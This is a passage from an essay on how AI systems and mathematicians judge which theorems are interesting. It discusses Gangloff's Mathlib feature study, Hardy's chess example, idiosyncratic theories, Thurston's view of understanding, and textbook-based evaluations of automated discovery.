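Gangloff tested whether structure predicts human choices. Files in Mathlib, the main Lean library, often begin with a list of their main results, which gave him 3,205 theorems that contributors had singled out. He also used named theorems and theorems from curated lists. He then checked whether a statistical model could identify these theorems using features of their statements, their proofs and the earlier results they depend on.

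The model ranked a main result above an unlisted theorem from the same subfield 78% of the time. For curated and named theorems, the figure was 83%. No single feature did as well. The length of the proof relative to the statement, which is also the basis of STP's elegancy filter, reached 69% for main results. The length of the longest chain of earlier results leading to the theorem reached 73%. The combined model favoured theorems that had long proofs relative to their statements, rested on long chains of results from several subfields and differed from what came before.

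These preferences also held in another library, Metamath. A five-feature version of the model trained on Mathlib predicted which of Metamath's theorems appear on a well-known list of 100 almost as well as a model trained on Metamath itself (77% against 78%). Preferences seemed to vary slightly between individual authors but not between subfields.

The model was much less successful at choosing between versions of the same theorem, as a proposer often must. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of singled-out theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the model being tested picked the real theorem in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice, and this advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant. Structure can therefore help to distinguish a major theorem from a minor lemma, but so far it has helped little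 in deciding which version of a theorem is worth stating.

### Chess problems and sealed theories

The usefulness U(x, T), defined earlier, is the solver's gain on a target T from training on a problem x. A problem x is idiosyncratic, whether or not anyone enjoys it, if U(x, T) is positive when T is another problem of the system's own peculiar kind but close to zero for every T outside that kind.

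G. H. Hardy's discussion of chess in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) shows why that omission matters. Hardy considered chess problems genuine but trivial mathematics. They can be ingenious and beautiful, but they lack seriousness, by which he meant that the ideas they connect are not significant. He said much the same about some facts about numbers. One example, which is surprising but leads to no further mathematics, is that 8,712 and 9,801 are the only four-digit numbers, apart from palindromes and numbers ending in zero, that are multiples of their own reversals (4 × 2,178 and 9 × 1,089).

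Checkmate problems are idiosyncratic by this definition because practice on them mostly helps with other checkmate problems. Many people love them, so human interest is not enough to make a problem useful elsewhere. But some questions about chess are not idiosyncratic. For example, whether a knight can visit every square exactly once is a case of a general question about paths through networks, and methods for answering it apply to networks unrelated to chess.

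The opposite case is a system whose problems interest nobody, even though the theory it builds from them is deep by every internal measure. Suppose it invents an operation on strings of symbols and proves 10,000 theorems about it. A dozen lemmas imply nearly all of them in a few steps, and branches of the theory that looked separate turn out to be connected.

This description leaves open whether the theory is idiosyncratic. It may have no consequences for anything else, or one of its lemmas, suitably translated, may answer a question about prime numbers that nobody has connected with it. People would be equally indifferent in both cases until somebody noticed the connection.

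A practical test would be to train a new solver on the system's theorems and see whether it improves on problems from elsewhere. Ota and colleagues did something similar when they gave their agent's lemmas to other language models, although the test problems came from the same branch of logic as the lemmas. Improvement would show that a theory is not idiosyncratic, but a lack of improvement would not rule out uses beyond the problems tested. For example, Apollonius wrote a deep theory of ellipses around 200 BC, when astronomers described the heavens with circles, and it was about 1,800 years before Kepler found that planets move in ellipses.

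### Structure or understanding

People who disagree about the sealed theory may be disagreeing about what makes mathematics interesting at all. One position says that interest lies in structure:

1. Which statements follow from which axioms doesn't depend on people.
2. Some theorems are more general than others, compress more proofs or connect more distant fields, and these differences can be measured.
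3. A theorem is interesting to the extent that it has these properties.
4. A system can therefore measure interest without consulting anyone.

On this view, the sealed theory is interesting, and people who ignore it are missing something. Its weakest claim is that the differences can be measured independently of people. As the example of "and" shows, a compression score depends on a choice of which statements matter, and the boundaries between fields are partly a matter of history. Gangloff's results support the third claim to some extent, since structure predicts much of what mathematicians single out. But he had to learn the feature weights from mathematicians' choices. The learned weights can then be applied without people, but this is a weaker kind of independence than the one claimed in the conclusion.

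The other position follows William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), which argues that the work of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Applied to interest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Theorems and proofs matter because they help people understand mathematics.
2. Whether a theorem does so depends on what people already know, how they think and how somebody explains it.
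3. Two theorems with equally rich structure can therefore differ in interest.
4. No measure that leaves people out can fully capture interest.

Thurston supported his view with examples from his own career. Early on, he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the field. He thought this was partly because his papers did little to help others understand his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the background, and the subject grew. He also noted that few people doubted the four-colour theorem after its computer proof, and he interpreted their unease about the proof as a wish to understand why the theorem was true.

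A defender of structure can accept all this and still reject the conclusion. People may find general, compressing theorems easier to think with because their memory is limited, and that reason would apply to any limited mind. An explanation might then affect how quickly people see that a theorem is interesting, but not whether it is.

Hermann Grassmann published a theory in 1844 that contained much of modern linear algebra, and mathematicians largely ignored it for decades. If interest depended on what people understood at the time, the theory would have been uninteresting in 1844, which seems wrong. A defender of Thurston's view can answer that interest depends on what people could come to understand. The sealed theory might then be interesting too, if somebody could explain it. The two positions would still differ on a theory that no person could ever follow, because it could have all the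 structure the first position requires without adding to human understanding.

### What a textbook can test

Most of the evidence about interest comes from human choices. Fermat's reward, used by Tsoukalas and colleagues, counts items from a textbook, and MINIMO's evaluation also used textbook theorems. One objection is that these tests measure similarity to human taste rather than worth. A concept as fruitful as the primes would get no reward in Fermat if the textbook left it out.

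One reply is that textbooks record more than taste, because they keep the ideas that later work has needed, such as divisibility. Gangloff's results support this for definitions but not for theorems. The best predictor of whether Mathlib contributors had listed a definition as a main one was how often later results in the library used it. For theorems, knowing about later use did not improve predictions based on the theorem and its proof.

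Another reply is that if a system with no exposure to human mathematics arrives at the primes, they are probably more than a human habit. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the system was. AM had Lenat's heuristics, and Fermat's agent had rules modelled on HR's and a measure written by a language model that had probably been trained on many textbooks. That training was not enough by itself, since the programs GPT-4o wrote without any search did only slightly better than random choice on average. MINIMO's network was not trained on any human text, so its success on textbook theorems is more independent evidence, but it was given those theorems and only had to prove them.

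Gangloff regards agreement between different communities' libraries as a step towards objectivity, but notes that everyone he could test belongs to present-day human mathematics. They might agree only because they share an education.

A match with a textbook is thus some evidence that a system has found something worthwhile, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. For example, AM found numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Comparing its results with a textbook that omitted these numbers would have given it no credit for them, although Ramanujan had thought them worth studying sixty years earlier.
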